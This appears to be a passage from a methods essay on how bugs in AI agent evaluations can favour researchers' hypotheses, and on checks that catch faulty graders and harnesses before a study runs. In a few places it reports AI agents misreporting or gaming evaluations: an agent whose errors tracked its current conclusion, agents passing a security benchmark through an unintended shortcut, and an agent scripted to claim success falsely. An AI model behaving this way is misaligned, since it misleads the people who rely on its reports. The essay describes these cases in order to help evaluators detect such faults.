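This is a sign test, which uses only the direction of each bug, not its size. If there were only three bugs and all three favoured the hypothesis, the chance would be 1 in 8, which is too high to mean much. If four of five bugs favoured it, the chance of at least four doing so would be 6 in 32, or about 19%. These figures are one-sided. If five unfavourable bugs would have been just as impressive, the 3% doubles to 6%, which is above the usual 5% threshold.

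Even the 3% assumes more than a real log can support. The bugs in one instrument often share a cause. The rehearsal for *Divergent strategies and convergent outcomes in autonomous materials discovery*, for example, exposed more than a dozen faults of a single type, and counting them as independent tosses would make the evidence look far stronger than it is. Suppose there is an even chance that the memory team's five bugs all come from a single mistaken assumption and therefore push the same way. The probability that all five are favourable is then

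½ × ½ + ½ × 1/32 ≈ 27%

*We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), a study of AI code review, has the same problem with its own data. Each case contains several claims, so the researchers chose not to use an error interval that treats each claim as independent. Bugs are grouped too, with several in the same codebase and often several by the same programmer.

Assuming that bugs are equally likely to err in either direction is no safer. *SciCode-Verified* (2026) reports 262 defects in 63 of the 64 test problems of the SciCode benchmark. Of the 200 defects with a direction, 192 (96%) lowered model scores and eight were too lenient. The other 62 were neutral. Some tests required agreement to one part in 10¹⁵, which is finer than ordinary computer arithmetic can guarantee, so every correct program failed.

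If the bugs in another benchmark followed the same proportions, an unbiased team that had predicted poor performance and found five bugs would see all five favour its prediction about 82% of the time (0.96⁵). A team that had predicted good performance would almost never see this. The SciCode proportions may not hold for other benchmarks, and a defect that lowers every model's score need not affect a comparison between two arms. But a test that rejects good work is often easier to write than one that accepts bad work, so a 50% chance that each bug favours the hypothesis is a poor starting assumption for any study whose hypothesis concerns the level of a score.

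Another problem arises when researchers label bugs as favourable or unfavourable after finding them. Suppose 30% of bugs are clearly favourable, 30% clearly unfavourable, and 40% could be described either way. Researchers who call every doubtful case favourable will label 70% of their bugs favourable, and a study that finds five bugs will then label all five favourable about 17% of the time.

It is often unclear which result a bug favoured, and some of these cases look clear at first. In the comparison of bypass and synthesis, the same fault worked against the hypothesis in one version of the system and for it in the next. A search component sometimes failed to start. Before a round of repairs, this happened in 21.2% of the relevant turns under synthesis and 5.2% under bypass. Although the fault was more common under synthesis, excluding the affected runs increased the lead of bypass from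 35.3 to 37.5 points, so the researchers concluded that the fault had been hiding part of the effect. After the repairs, the fault affected only synthesis in the main set of conversations. Excluding the affected runs now raised the score for synthesis and left bypass unchanged, which narrowed the gap.

Readers also see only the logs that somebody chose to publish. Suppose 32 teams each find five bugs, and each bug is independently as likely to favour the expected result as to work against it. There is a 64% chance that at least one team will find five favourable bugs, and that team will have the most striking result to report. The 1 in 32 chance applies to a team chosen in advance, not to one that readers hear about because of its result. Collecting errors from a large set of papers, as researchers have done with statistical errors in psychology, avoids part of this problem because the papers'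 authors do not choose which errors to report.

### An agent whose errors changed sides

The most lopsided tally comes from the weakest source, *My mistakes changed direction when my conclusion did*. Its author, Tenner, claims to be an autonomous AI agent that surveyed 1,551 web servers listed as selling goods or data for digital currency. The survey consisted of one unpaid request to each server to see whether it replied with payment terms. Tenner expected most of the servers to be dead, but the first pass found 66% of them working.

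Four errors had made the market look worse than it was. In one, the program read only the first part of a reply and treated the fragment as invalid. In another, it sent servers a different type of request from the one their listings specified. Correcting them all raised the figure to 97.6%. Tenner then published an essay arguing that the supply was real, and the next four errors all made the market look better. For example, 16 servers asked for payment at addresses that differed from those in their listings, and Tenner dismissed all 16 mismatches as differences in capital letters when only one was.

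All eight errors matched the conclusion that Tenner held at the time. If errors were independent and equally likely to fall either way, as the sign test assumes, this would happen by chance once in 256 times. Tenner's explanation is that a language model continues from the text it has already written, so a conclusion in that text makes a convenient explanation easier to accept. This is plausible, and it would matter for any researcher who lets an agent write up results before the checks are finished.

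But nobody has verified the account, including the claim that an AI wrote it, and the page asks readers for money. Tenner also decided what counted as an error and which way each one pushed the result. The eight errors are not independent either, because Tenner describes the first four as the same kind of mistake, and two of the later ones concern the same payment addresses. The change of direction also has an explanation that doesn't depend on what Tenner believed. Once 97.6% of the servers counted as working, almost no room was left for errors that made working servers look broken, so any large errors still to be found in that figure would have had to make the market look better than it was.

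## Have other sciences measured this lean?

Psychologists have measured this lean in two kinds of human error, mistakes in recording observations and misprinted statistics in journal articles. The recording mistakes tended to favour what the observer expected, and the misprints tended to favour statistical significance, which is usually, but not always, what researchers hope for. Both findings rest on far more errors than anyone has collected in AI agent studies. Of the bugs that agent researchers have described in their own instruments, only about ten clearly lean toward or away from the expected result.

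### Observers who record the wrong thing

In *How Often Are Our Numbers Wrong?* (1978), the psychologist Robert Rosenthal pooled 21 studies in which researchers had checked observers' records for mistakes. About 1% of the observations were wrong, and about two thirds of the errors favoured the observer's hypothesis.

If people with the same habits graded the memory study by hand, they would make errors in about 1% of the sessions in each arm. With two thirds of those errors in favour of memory and one third against, the memory arm's success rate would rise by

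1% × (2/3 − 1/3) ≈ 0.33 percentage points

and the control arm's would fall by the same amount. The measured benefit of memory would be about 0.7 points too high. That is a small bias compared with the 12 points that appeared when the harness lost a fifth of the control sessions.

An experiment by Kennedy and Uphoff (1939) suggests that observers' beliefs cause the lean. Observers recorded guesses in a telepathy test. Those who believed in telepathy made more of the errors that raised the number of correct guesses, and disbelievers made more of the errors that lowered it. Both groups did the same task, so the difference can't come from the task making one kind of error easier. Agent studies lack this comparison. They need it because some instruments err mostly in one direction whatever anyone expects. In the SciCode benchmark, for example, 96% of the defects with a direction lowered scores.

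Other evidence is weaker. Scott, Burton and Yarrow (1967) found that observations recorded by the study's senior author supported the hypothesis more than those recorded by observers who didn't know it. But the observers had too little training, and the reliability of their records ranged from −0.09 to 0.91, where 1 is perfect. Some of the difference may therefore come from differences in skill rather than expectation.

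Rosenthal is better known for studying how a researcher's expectations can change what other people do. Harris and Rosenthal call these interpersonal expectancy effects in *Human Performance Research*. A recording error, by contrast, changes only the record of what people did. Agent studies can have both problems. One harness accidentally warned web-browsing agents about a disturbance on the page, which changed what they did, so even a perfect grader could not have corrected the problem.

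Observers make recording errors before there is an overall result to like or dislike, so closer checking of unwelcome results cannot explain the lean that Rosenthal found. His finding is the best evidence that errors can favour a hypothesis from the start, although it concerns people making one observation at a time.

### P-values that do not match their own statistics

For each statistical test, psychology articles usually report a test statistic, its degrees of freedom (which depend on the amount of data and the type of test) and a p-value. Anyone can calculate the p-value from the other two, so a mismatch reveals an error even when the raw data are unavailable.

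Bakker and Wicherts (2011), in *The (mis)reporting of statistical results in psychology journals*, recalculated results from 281 articles. About 18% of the results were misreported, and about 15% of the articles had at least one conclusion that changed on recalculation. The errors that changed a conclusion made a non-significant result significant more often than the reverse, and they were often in line with what the researchers expected. To learn how the errors had arisen, Bakker and Wicherts asked for the raw data behind the affected articles. In a passage quoted by Gelman (2011), in *more bad news the misreporting of statistical results in psychology journals*, they report that only 24% of those asked shared it.

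Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015) made a larger count in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*. They used statcheck, a free program that finds results printed in the standard format of the American Psychological Association, recalculates each p-value and compares it with the printed one. The program allows for rounding. For example, it accepts "t(28) = 2.0, p < .05". A t of exactly 2.0 gives p = .055, but the printed 2.0 may have been rounded down from just under 2.05, which gives p just below .05.

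The program read 258,105 results in 16,695 articles from eight journals. Half of the articles had at least one mismatch. In 12.9% of all the articles, a mismatch crossed the .05 threshold and so may have changed a conclusion. Nuijten and colleagues call this a gross inconsistency. They also give separate rates of gross inconsistency for results reported as significant and as non-significant, so we can calculate the number of errors in each direction.

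| | Reported as significant | Reported as non-significant |
|---|---|---|
| Results | 197,639 | 52,432 |
| Share with a gross inconsistency | 1.56% | 0.97% |
| Number with a gross inconsistency (calculated) | about 3,080 | about 510 |

About 86% of the gross inconsistencies were therefore results reported as significant that were not significant when recalculated. Nuijten and colleagues estimate that these errors raised the share of significant results by 2.2 percentage points, averaged over journals and years. The counts in the table imply an increase of about one point. On either estimate, most of the significant results in these journals stay significant after recalculation.

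### How much of the 86% is bias?

A mismatch shows that at least one of the three numbers is wrong, but usually not which one. Nuijten and colleagues give the example of an author who types "F(2,56) = 1.203, p < .001" when the statistic was 12.03. Statcheck counts this as a false claim of significance, although the p-value and the conclusion are right.

This affects how many errors we should expect in each direction without any bias. About 79% of the results in the table were reported as significant. If misprints in the test statistics were random, and equally likely to cross the threshold in either group, about 79% of the gross inconsistencies would be among the results reported as significant. The observed share was 86%, which is only a little higher.

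If the p-values were wrong instead, the lean is much stronger. About 55,000 results were non-significant on recalculation, and 5.6% of them appeared in print as significant, while only 0.26% of the roughly 195,000 significant results appeared as non-significant. The first rate is more than 20 times the second, but the comparison exaggerates the bias, because an author can easily round .06 down to "less than .05", while few people would misprint a p-value below .001 as non-significant.

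*The Search for Significance*, a study of p-values in experimental psychology, tried to narrow down the cause of the mismatches. For each mismatch that involved a chi-squared test, it tried every number of degrees of freedom from 1 to 1,000. In 76.8% of these cases, no number made the printed p-value correct. Most of these errors must therefore involve the p-value or the test statistic, but the method can't separate the two.

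A single misunderstanding can also produce several false alarms. *Statistical reporting inconsistencies in experimental philosophy* describes an article in which statcheck flagged all 15 chi-squared tests, nine of them as gross inconsistencies. One was reported as "χ²(120) = 9.8, p = .002", for which the recalculated p-value was 1. The printed p-value would be right with one degree of freedom instead of 120. The article may have given another number, such as the sample size, where the degrees of freedom belong. The researchers excluded the article as an outlier, but a program that processes thousands of articles will include others like it.

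Thomas Schmidt criticised statcheck itself in *Sources of false positives and false negatives in the STATCHECK algorithm* (2016). Researchers who run many tests often raise their p-values to allow for the higher chance of a false positive. Statcheck can't detect this correction, so it flags articles that apply it properly and passes articles that wrongly omit it.

Nuijten and colleagues argued that corrections were too rare to matter, because only 0.3% of their articles contained the word "Bonferroni", a common correction method. Their own validation study suggests that corrections are more common than that. They compared statcheck with a manual check of 49 articles from *Willingness to Share Research Data*, by Wicherts, Bakker and Molenaar. Excluding results printed as "p = .000", which the two checks deliberately treated differently, 11 of the 45 results that statcheck flagged were legitimate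 corrections. Statcheck did better on gross inconsistencies, which it found in 1.0% of results, compared with 0.9% in the manual check.

Schmidt's criticism weakens the claim that half of psychology articles contain an error, but it does not explain the lean toward significance. A correction raises the p-value, so it can only make statcheck report that a significant result was wrongly printed as non-significant. Removing these false alarms would make the lean stronger. One-sided tests can cause false alarms in the opposite direction, because they can halve the p-value. Statcheck accepts a mismatch that a one-sided test would explain if the article mentions such tests anywhere, but an article that used one without saying so will appear to have exaggerated its result.

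So the lean toward significance is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Nuijten and colleagues offer three possible causes. Some researchers may round p-values down on purpose, which about 20% of psychologists in one survey admitted to doing. Researchers may fail to double-check results they expected. Or they may make errors equally in both directions, while journals prefer to publish the significant results. The data can't separate these causes. They also don't include the researchers' hypotheses, so a significant result counts the same whether or not the researchers hoped for it.

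### The charge of the electron after Millikan

The best-known story about this kind of bias comes from physics. Robert Millikan measured the charge of the electron from the motion of tiny oil drops in an electric field. His value was slightly too low because he had used an incorrect figure for the viscosity of air. In a 1974 speech, the physicist Richard Feynman said that later measurements were each a little higher than the one before, until they settled at the right value. He said that physicists who got a number far above Millikan's looked for a reason it might be wrong, but didn't look as hard when their number was close to his.

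An invented example shows how this could happen. In the units used at the time (10⁻¹⁰ electrostatic units), Millikan's value was 4.774 and the true value is 4.803. Suppose a physicist's apparatus has one fault that raises the reading by 0.030 and another that lowers it by 0.020. The reading is then 4.813. This looks too high, so the physicist searches for a fault, finds the first one and repairs it. The reading falls to 4.783, and the physicist stops searching because this is close to Millikan's value. The repair was correct, but the error has doubled from 0.010 to 0.020 because the second fault is still there.

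The historical values do not fit Feynman's account well.

| Year | Source | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1917 | Millikan, from oil drops | 4.774 ± 0.005 |
| 1929 | Raymond Birge's survey of physical constants | 4.770 ± 0.005 |
| 1941 | Birge's later survey | 4.8025 ± 0.0010 |
| Today | Accepted value | 4.8032 |

Between 1917 and 1929 the standard value went down slightly. Birge's 1929 figure still relied on Millikan's experiment, recalculated with newer values of other constants. From the late 1920s, physicists could also calculate the charge from X-ray measurements of crystals, which gave higher values, around 4.80 by the early 1930s. They published the disagreement and argued about which method was at fault. New measurements then showed that Millikan's figure for the viscosity of air was about 0.4% too low. The calculated charge depends on viscosity to the power 3/2, so this error made the charge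 about 0.6% too low, enough to explain the whole gap.

This looks more like a disagreement between two methods, followed by a correction, than a slow rise in values published by physicists who were afraid to contradict Millikan. Feynman may still have been right about some of them, because published values do not show how hard anyone searched for errors or which results went unpublished. His story clearly explains why physicists now sometimes hide the final number from themselves until they have finished checking, but it does not measure how often errors favour the expected result.

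Millikan's error resembles a bug that affects every session, because he used the same wrong value for the viscosity of air for every drop. His stated uncertainty was about a sixth of the actual error.

### What carries over to software

The closest counterpart to Rosenthal's observers is a person who grades agent sessions and knows which arm each one came from. A language model that grades sessions also makes a new judgement each time, and it might lean in the same way if its instructions reveal the hypothesis. Nobody can infer the size of that lean from studies of human observers. Code that grades sessions applies a fixed rule, so any lean has to enter when someone writes or changes the code. The same mistake can then affect thousands of sessions.

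This makes the outcome of a single study much less predictable. A person who records 10,000 observations at Rosenthal's rates will make about 100 errors, some 67 of them favourable, and the balance will almost always favour the hypothesis. An agent study may have only three serious bugs. If each independently has a two-thirds chance of being favourable, most will be unfavourable in about 26% of such studies. A single large bug can also outweigh the others.

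Agent papers can contain errors like misprinted p-values, because people copy numbers into their abstracts and tables too. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* made this kind of error when its abstract overstated the gap between the study's two arms. But checking whether printed numbers agree will seldom expose a bug in the harness or grader, because the bug changes the data before anyone calculates the statistics. When a reply limit gave one of Otterson's models a 217–0 lead, the p-value followed correctly from the false count.

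The psychology studies have a large advantage over the lists of bugs in agent papers because they looked for errors that nobody had noticed. Statcheck recalculated every result it could read, whether or not anyone suspected an error, and the studies that Rosenthal pooled checked observers' records for mistakes the observers had missed. Most lists of agent bugs contain only what somebody happened to find, often after a strange or disappointing result. The closest equivalent in agent research is an audit of a whole benchmark, such as the audit of SciCode, but this shows whether defects raise or lower scores, not whether they favour what a particular team predicted.

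Even a thorough outside audit can check only the studies that release their records. Nuijten and colleagues report that *Willingness to Share Research Data* found more reporting errors in articles whose authors did not share their data. If agent research is similar, the studies that outsiders can check will have fewer errors than the rest.

A lean as strong as Rosenthal's would also be hard to detect in software. Researchers would need about 70 independent bugs, each with a known direction and a prediction recorded in advance, to have an 80% chance of finding it with a two-sided sign test at the 5% level.

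## Which checks can find bugs before the first session?

Before the memory team runs any session that counts, it can test its instrument on inputs whose correct scores it already knows. Most of these tests cost little because they use a short script in place of a language model. At this stage, the team also has no result that it might want to protect.

### What a check is worth

Suppose the team thinks its hypothesis is as likely to be true as false. If the instrument works, the study gives a positive result with probability 0.8 when memory helps and 0.05 when it doesn't. After a positive result, the probability that memory helps is

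0.8 / (0.8 + 0.05) ≈ 94%

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the instrument has a bug that always returns a positive result. A positive result then has probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.82 if memory helps and 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.145 if it doesn't, so the team's belief rises only to

0.82 / (0.82 + 0.145) ≈ 85%

Cutting the chance of the bug to 2% raises the figure back to 92%. Running more sessions would help less, because even with unlimited sessions, so that the study never missed a real benefit, the figure would be 1 / (1 + 0.145), or 87%.

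To lower the chance of such a bug from 10% to 2%, the checks must catch about 82% of these bugs. Of 1,000 instruments, 100 would have the bug, and catching 82 of them would leave 18 among the 918 that passed. The team's belief would be 89% if the checks caught half of the bugs, and would stay at 85% if they could not catch this bug, however many checks the team ran.

A bug that always returns a negative result would make a negative finding less informative, but it would not weaken a positive one. With a 10% chance of such a bug, a negative result would lower the team's belief to 23% instead of 17%. The team doesn't know which result it will get, so it needs checks for both kinds of bug. The 10% is invented, and none of the studies discussed here measures how often an agent study contains a bug this severe.

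### Eight checks for the memory study

For each check in the table, the team first copies the instrument, adds the fault listed in the last column to the copy, and confirms that the check fails. The team then runs the check on the real instrument. Without the first step, a pass could mean that the check never ran or could not fail.

| Check | Input | Expected output | Bug it exposes | Fault to plant |
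|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | A script that changes the address on order 4471 and tells the customer the right delivery date | Pass | The grader rejects correct work | An answer key with the old address |
| Do-nothing agent | A script that says goodbye at once | Fail | A missing or faulty verdict becomes a success | A grader that passes by default |
| Wrong answers | Scripts that each get one thing wrong | Fail, every time | The grader ignores a requirement | A grader with no date check |
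| Scoring a record twice | One saved session, scored again after some others | The same verdict and an unchanged database | The grader alters what it grades, or the order of grading matters | A grader that leaves its own solution in the database |
| Malformed queries | Misspelled fields, impossible dates and unknown order numbers, sent to every tool | An error that names the problem | A tool returns everything or nothing | A database that ignores unknown fields |
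| Comparison of prompts | Everything the model receives in each arm | No difference except the memory tool and its notes | One arm gets a hint or a different limit | An extra sentence in one prompt |
| Identical arms | The same saved sessions, passed through both arms | Identical scores | The harness treats the arms differently | A harness that loses a fifth of one arm's sessions |
| Planted effect | Scripts that solve 100 of 200 tasks without memory and 120 of 200 with it | A benefit of 10 points | The harness or analysis hides or reverses a difference | Swapped arm labels |

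The team needs both the reference solution and the scripts that should fail, because either kind alone would be a one-sided search.

### Does the grader give the right verdict?

A script should submit the reference solution by the same route as an agent's work, calling the tools through the harness and ending the conversation as the agent would. A team that hands the answer straight to the grader would miss faults like the one at HAL, where the grader never ran on many of the sessions. The script should also try several acceptable forms of the answer, such as "12 May" and "May 12". When Chen planted faults in graders to test eight checks, only the check that used an alternative spelling caught graders that matched text too strictly.

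A reference solution can share a mistake with the answer key, especially if the same programmer wrote both. For example, if both contain a customer's old work address, the solution passes and the bug goes unnoticed. Someone else should solve the tasks by hand. For one set of 40 tasks in *Navital Gym* (2026), a collection of test environments based on Indian office work, a reviewer solved every task independently and agreed with the key each time.

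The team should also repeat this check on the day of the run, because an environment can change after it is built. The benchmark OSWorld tests agents on ordinary computer software, including some live websites. Zhu and colleagues found in 2025 that changes to those websites had broken 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks, often because the grader looked for a part of a page that had moved. They report that this lowered the score of a leading open-source agent by 28 percentage points. Since 13 of 46 is 28%, a loss that large would mean the agent could otherwise have solved all 13 tasks. Zhu and colleagues recommend freezing the environment when a benchmark is released. In *EnvOS* (2026), Kadu, Gopal and colleagues do something similar by generating simulated applications from a fixed seed, so that records change during a session only when the experiment requires it.

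A do-nothing agent should fail even the tasks where the right response is to refuse. But a do-nothing agent passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o passed 35%. When an agent refuses a request, the database looks the same whether it checked the rules or never read the request, so the grader needs other evidence. *Navital Gym* requires a decision and a reason code, so that an agent cannot pass by declining without reading the order.

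Since 2025, some developers have run do-nothing agents on their benchmarks while building them. *Navital Gym* requires that agents can solve no more than 25% of tasks without reading anything. On 50 tasks about UPI, an Indian payment system, an agent that gave empty answers and one that always refused solved none, and one that always gave the most common answer solved two. But τ-bench's rule is still in use, and Liu applied it in the 2026 audit of HAL. According to Chen, Gao and Zhou audited 300 retail records from τ³-bench, a later benchmark in the same series, and found 24 in which the score disagreed with the recorded actions.

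Wrong answers are a harder test of the grader, because each can be almost right. For order 4471, one script could change the address but give the wrong date, another could give the right date but leave the address unchanged, and a third could do both correctly but add a refund nobody requested. The grader in CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can break into websites, could accept a failed attack. One type of attack makes a database pause by running a command called SLEEP. The grader accepted the attack if the word SLEEP appeared in the database's log, whether or not the command had run. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this inflated scores by about 33 percentage points.

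The researchers found another fault in CVE-Bench because agents kept succeeding at one kind of attack in trial runs. The agents were supposed to make the website contact a forbidden server, but they could also pass by contacting it themselves. Closing this shortcut lowered success rates by 10%. The researchers' checklist recommends investigating unexpected results, including agents failing easy tasks or succeeding only on hard ones.

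Shahidi, Poon and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Factory*, describe an AI agent that builds coding benchmarks from changes programmers have made to Meta's software. They tested its grader, a language model, on 142 tasks. The grader passed the programmers' own solution every time and never passed a change that only added a comment, a solution to a different task or meaningless padding of the right length. But it passed 8% to 28% of solutions that covered only the first half of the files they should have changed. Some of those partial solutions may have been good enough, but a grader is most likely to make mistakes on near misses like these, so the memory team should write more of them than obvious failures.

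### Twelve planted claims and a lost effect

*We Fixed the Scorer First* gives more detail on what makes a wrong answer useful for testing a scorer. The study compares ways of using language models to review code. Another model, the scorer, decides whether each claim in a review is true. The researcher first mixed in 206 invented claims, and the scorer rejected them all. But many mentioned things that did not exist in the code, so the scorer could spot them without reading closely.

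The researcher then made a harder test with 12 true claims and 12 false ones. Each false claim was a true claim changed just enough to make it false, for example by giving the wrong location for a bug. In the first version, the labels revealed which claims were false, and true and false claims alternated. The researcher discarded that version before using any of its scores and made another with meaningless labels and a random order. The scorer rejected all 12 false claims, accepted 11 of the true ones and declined to judge the last.

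This is good evidence that the scorer doesn't accept everything, but 12 claims is a small sample. Six of the false claims said that the code was correct, and the scorer could have rejected those without reading the code, because all the other claims reported problems. Only the remaining six required reading the code, and a scorer that misses a third of such claims would still catch all six about 9% of the time.

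The study's main result then lost statistical significance. Reviews with a second pass had found the bug planted in the code in 22 of 24 runs, compared with 14 of 24 for reviews with a single pass (p = 0.017). In another comparison, the researcher's system had found the bug in 18 of 24 runs and a rival tool in 9 (p = 0.019). But the 24 runs were eight cases run three times each. When the researcher treated each case as one unit, the p-values rose to 0.0625 and 0.109.

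The 12 planted claims could not have prevented this, because they tested whether the scorer could judge a claim, and the error was in the calculation of significance. They also didn't test the program that produced the lost result, a separate keyword search that decided whether a review had found the planted bug. Some of the validation also came later than the title suggests. A second model agreed with the scorer on 40 verdicts, but only after most of the systems in the comparison had been scored.

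### Scoring the same record twice

Chen's harness would have failed this check. The team should score other sessions between the two attempts. In Chen's tests, some planted faults made a verdict depend on the order in which sessions were scored, and only the check that varied the order caught them.

Two matching results don't show that either is right. In *Divergent strategies and convergent outcomes in autonomous materials discovery*, 16 agents searched a database for the material that could store the most methane. Eight of them had to repeat their final calculation before reporting it, and all eight reproduced their result. But seven of the eight had chosen an entry with missing ions, which left empty space that the real material does not have. Repeating the calculation could not reveal this because each repeat used the same faulty entry as the original.

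The researcher knew about the entry because a check of the data before launch had compared the electric charges in each structure. It flagged 406 entries whose charges didn't balance, including six with enough false space to distort the search. The agents did not receive the list. The memory team could run a similar check on its data, for example by looking for orders with a delivery date before the purchase date.

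### Do the tools and the arms work as described?

The checks should include malformed queries, because agents will send them. A single query with a misspelled field name would have exposed one of the database faults in *Intent Drift at SME Scale*. The team should also use a pretend model to send the harness bad replies, such as an empty message, a tool call with a missing bracket and a sentence that stops halfway. Developers seem to test the code that handles these replies poorly. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (2026) reports that existing tests run less than half of the harness code that depends on a model's output. Its own automatically generated tests found 122 bugs in widely used agent systems, 88 of them previously unknown. Developers had confirmed 69. Many such bugs may not affect a study's result, but finding so many suggests that a borrowed harness needs testing too.

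To compare prompts, the team should save the exact text and settings that the harness sends to the model. Saving the prompt's source files is not enough, because the harness may add to them, cut them or fail to send them. Kadu and colleagues similarly distinguish in their logs between pages that the application served and pages that reached the model. Chen, who compared agents with English and Chinese instructions, used an automatic check to confirm that each document matched the approved version for its arm character for character. The memory team can start with each customer's first conversation, when there are no notes yet and the prompts should differ only in the description of the memory tool. The team should compare the settings too, because comparing only the text would not have revealed that Otterson's harness capped the replies of one model and not the other.

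In the identical-arms check, passing the same saved sessions through both arms removes random error, so even one score that differs between the arms indicates a fault. Live agents are a weaker test. In the earlier example, a harness that lost a fifth of one arm's sessions created a 12-point gap. With 200 live sessions in each arm, that gap would be statistically significant only about two times in three. The team should still run some live sessions, because saved ones can't expose a bug that depends on how an agent reacts.

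Small live tests are also easy to misread. In *We Fixed the Scorer First*, two arms began with identical prompts, yet the first pass found the planted bug in 15 of 24 runs in one arm and 20 of 24 in the other. The gap is 21 percentage points, but its standard error would be about 12 points even if the runs were independent, so it doesn't prove a fault. A small gap doesn't prove that the arms are equal, either. *Contain, Conform, Compare* (2026), a study of small coding agents, reports null results as "no difference was detected" because none of its experiments was large enough to establish equality. The study also alternates sessions from different arms so that they run at the same times of day and under the same load, and the memory team should do the same.

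The same idea can test the analysis code. The team can take rehearsal sessions from agents without memory, divide the customers at random into two imaginary arms, and run the analysis. If it does this 1,000 times, about 50 results should be significant at the 5% level. Many more than 50 would suggest that the code treats several sessions with one customer as independent. Shahidi and colleagues ran a similar test on rules for accepting a benchmark, which require stronger models to score higher than weaker ones. When they shuffled the results so that no model was really stronger, at most 0.22% of the benchmarks passed.

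A planted effect should be about as large as the one the study expects. Shahidi and colleagues told a coding agent to make no changes and then claim success, and its pass rate fell from 76% to 0%. This shows that the grader did not rely on the agent's claim, but almost any working benchmark could detect a fall that large. When they told the agent to narrate its work in old-fashioned English, the rate fell from 76% to 66%. With only 38 tasks to compare, they could not tell whether that fall was real. If the memory team expects a benefit of 10 points, it should plant an effect of 10 points. It can use scripts with fixed outcomes to check that the software reports exactly that number with the right sign. This would also catch a reversed verdict like the one in the *Plan Pointers* study.

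### Breaking the instrument on purpose

Checks can miss a bug even when they pass on a good version of the software and fail on a bad one, which is the usual evidence that they work. Xu and Tao (2026), in *Discriminating Fixture Coverage in Agent-Infrastructure Verification Suites*, studied software that rebuilds a chat from messages that may arrive late, twice or out of order. Their 11 checks all passed on the correct version, and eight failed on a version with many faults. But when Xu and Tao removed only the safeguard that discards repeated messages, every check still passed.

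A second safeguard had hidden the fault. It rejected any message whose sequence number was not higher than the last one, which caught every repeated message in the tests. The memory team could make the same mistake by testing its grader with a wrong answer that has both the wrong address and the wrong date. A grader that had lost its date check would still reject that answer because of the address. The team needs wrong answers with one error each, and it should remove the grader's requirements one at a time.

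Xu and Tao added a twelfth check, froze the set and asked a critical reader to specify ten new faults without seeing the test inputs. The checks caught five. Of the rest, three made no difference on any test input, and two corrupted internal data that none of the checks could inspect. After adding new inputs, Xu and Tao caught the five missed faults, but they rightly do not treat this as a second independent test.

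Chen's checks did better, detecting 54 of 57 planted faults, but Chen had written both the checks and the faults. The three misses were the same fault in three settings, a grader that hid its own crashes. The check for crashes found none, and its result was recorded as "not applicable". Kadu and colleagues guard against this by never counting a check as passed if it cannot reach a verdict.

Chen also found that some checks were redundant. For example, removing the reference solution would not have let any of the planted faults through. This is a poor reason to leave it out, because none of those faults made a grader reject everything, which is a fault that a reference solution would reveal. The most valuable check used a do-nothing agent and similar failures, and it caught 15 faults that every other check missed.

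Kadu and colleagues gave their system 39 corrupted session records from outside its test set, and it caught 25. Simple checks of the logs caught four. The records were from finished sessions, so this is only indirect evidence about checks before a run. But detection rates in the two tests with outside faults were 50% and 64%, well below Chen's 95%. If the memory team's checks caught the always-positive bug at these rates, the team's belief after a positive result would be about 89% or 90% at the two lower rates and almost 94% at Chen's. These rates can't simply be applied to another study, because faults chosen to defeat a set of checks may be harder to catch than ordinary bugs, and faults chosen by the person who wrote the checks may be easier. Asking a colleague to plant the faults is still an easy improvement.

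A perfect detection rate may only reflect how the researchers chose their tasks. The tests in *VerifierBench* (2026), a benchmark for writing graders, detect every planted fault in all 222 tasks, across 1,410 combinations of task and fault. But the researchers only included tasks whose tests detected every fault. The benchmark does have a good way to keep one safeguard from hiding the absence of another, which is to disable, for the test, any second requirement that would mask the planted fault.

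A broken-grader test should also include the real grader. Shahidi and colleagues broke the grading in five ways. They compared solutions with the wrong reference, read only the agent's account of its work, removed the reference, scored by length, and lowered the pass mark from 60 to 10 out of 100. Their acceptance rules rejected all five versions, but this was weak evidence that the rules could detect a broken grader, because they also rejected the real one. The 52 tasks were too few to show the required 5-point gap between some pairs of models. A more lenient rule, written before the rescoring, accepted the real grader and still rejected the five broken ones.

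The grader that relied on the agent's own account still ranked the models correctly. It failed only because its scores were too high, and with a pass mark of exactly 94 it would have been accepted. So a correct ranking of models is weak evidence that a grader works. Running the grader on a script that does nothing but report success tests for this fault more directly.

### Asking a model to audit the tasks

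Language models can look for contradictions that the team did not think to test for. *BENCHGUARD* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that gives a model a task's instructions, reference solution, grader and environment settings and asks it whether these contradict each other. On ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks that nine subject experts had helped to review, the program found 12 defects that the benchmark's creators later confirmed, including some that made tasks impossible to solve.

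BIXBench, a set of biology tasks, provides a fairer test of what the program misses. Experts had independently reviewed 50 of the tasks and revised 17, and Tu and colleagues divided those revisions into 24 separate issues. Five models together identified 20 of the 24, while the best single model identified 13. The audit by all five cost $14.38 and took less than 12 minutes. The cheapest model identified 11 issues for 53 cents. All five models also noticed a problem the experts had missed, which was that one reference solution left out two samples without any instruction to do so.

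The low price doesn't include the time needed to read the findings. The five models produced 383 findings for the 50 tasks, including duplicates. Depending on the model, between 23% and 47% of the findings on the 17 revised tasks matched an expert's correction exactly. Some of the rest were real problems the experts had overlooked, but others were not. Tu and colleagues argue that an expert needs only a few seconds to review a false alarm, which seems optimistic to me for a question such as whether a statistical analysis should have adjusted for sex.

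For the memory study, an audit like this could find that a task never asks for the delivery date although the grader requires it. It would be less likely to find a fault in the harness, which is not among the four things the program reads, or a grader fault that appears only when the grader runs twice. The team should leave its hypothesis out of the instructions, so that the hypothesis doesn't lead the model to search harder for bugs that shift the results in one direction.

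### A rehearsal with real agents

Scripts do only what their programmers thought of, so the last step before the main run is a smoke run with real agents. The materials study's 65.5-hour rehearsal used two agents that the study plan had excluded from the analysis in advance. It exposed more than a dozen misleading signals of success. For instance, nobody had tested the monitor for stalled sessions on a running session. A file could also look active after its session had frozen or died, so the main study checked whether each agent's transcript was still growing.

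The memory team could apply the researcher's rule, which was to judge each step by what it had produced, as follows.

| Signal of success | What to check instead |
|---|---|
| The memory tool reports "note saved" | The next conversation's prompt contains the note |
| The agent says it has changed the address | The database shows the new address on order 4471 |
| The harness marks a session as complete | A verdict from the grader exists for that session |
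| The program reports that all sessions have finished | Each arm has 200 verdicts |

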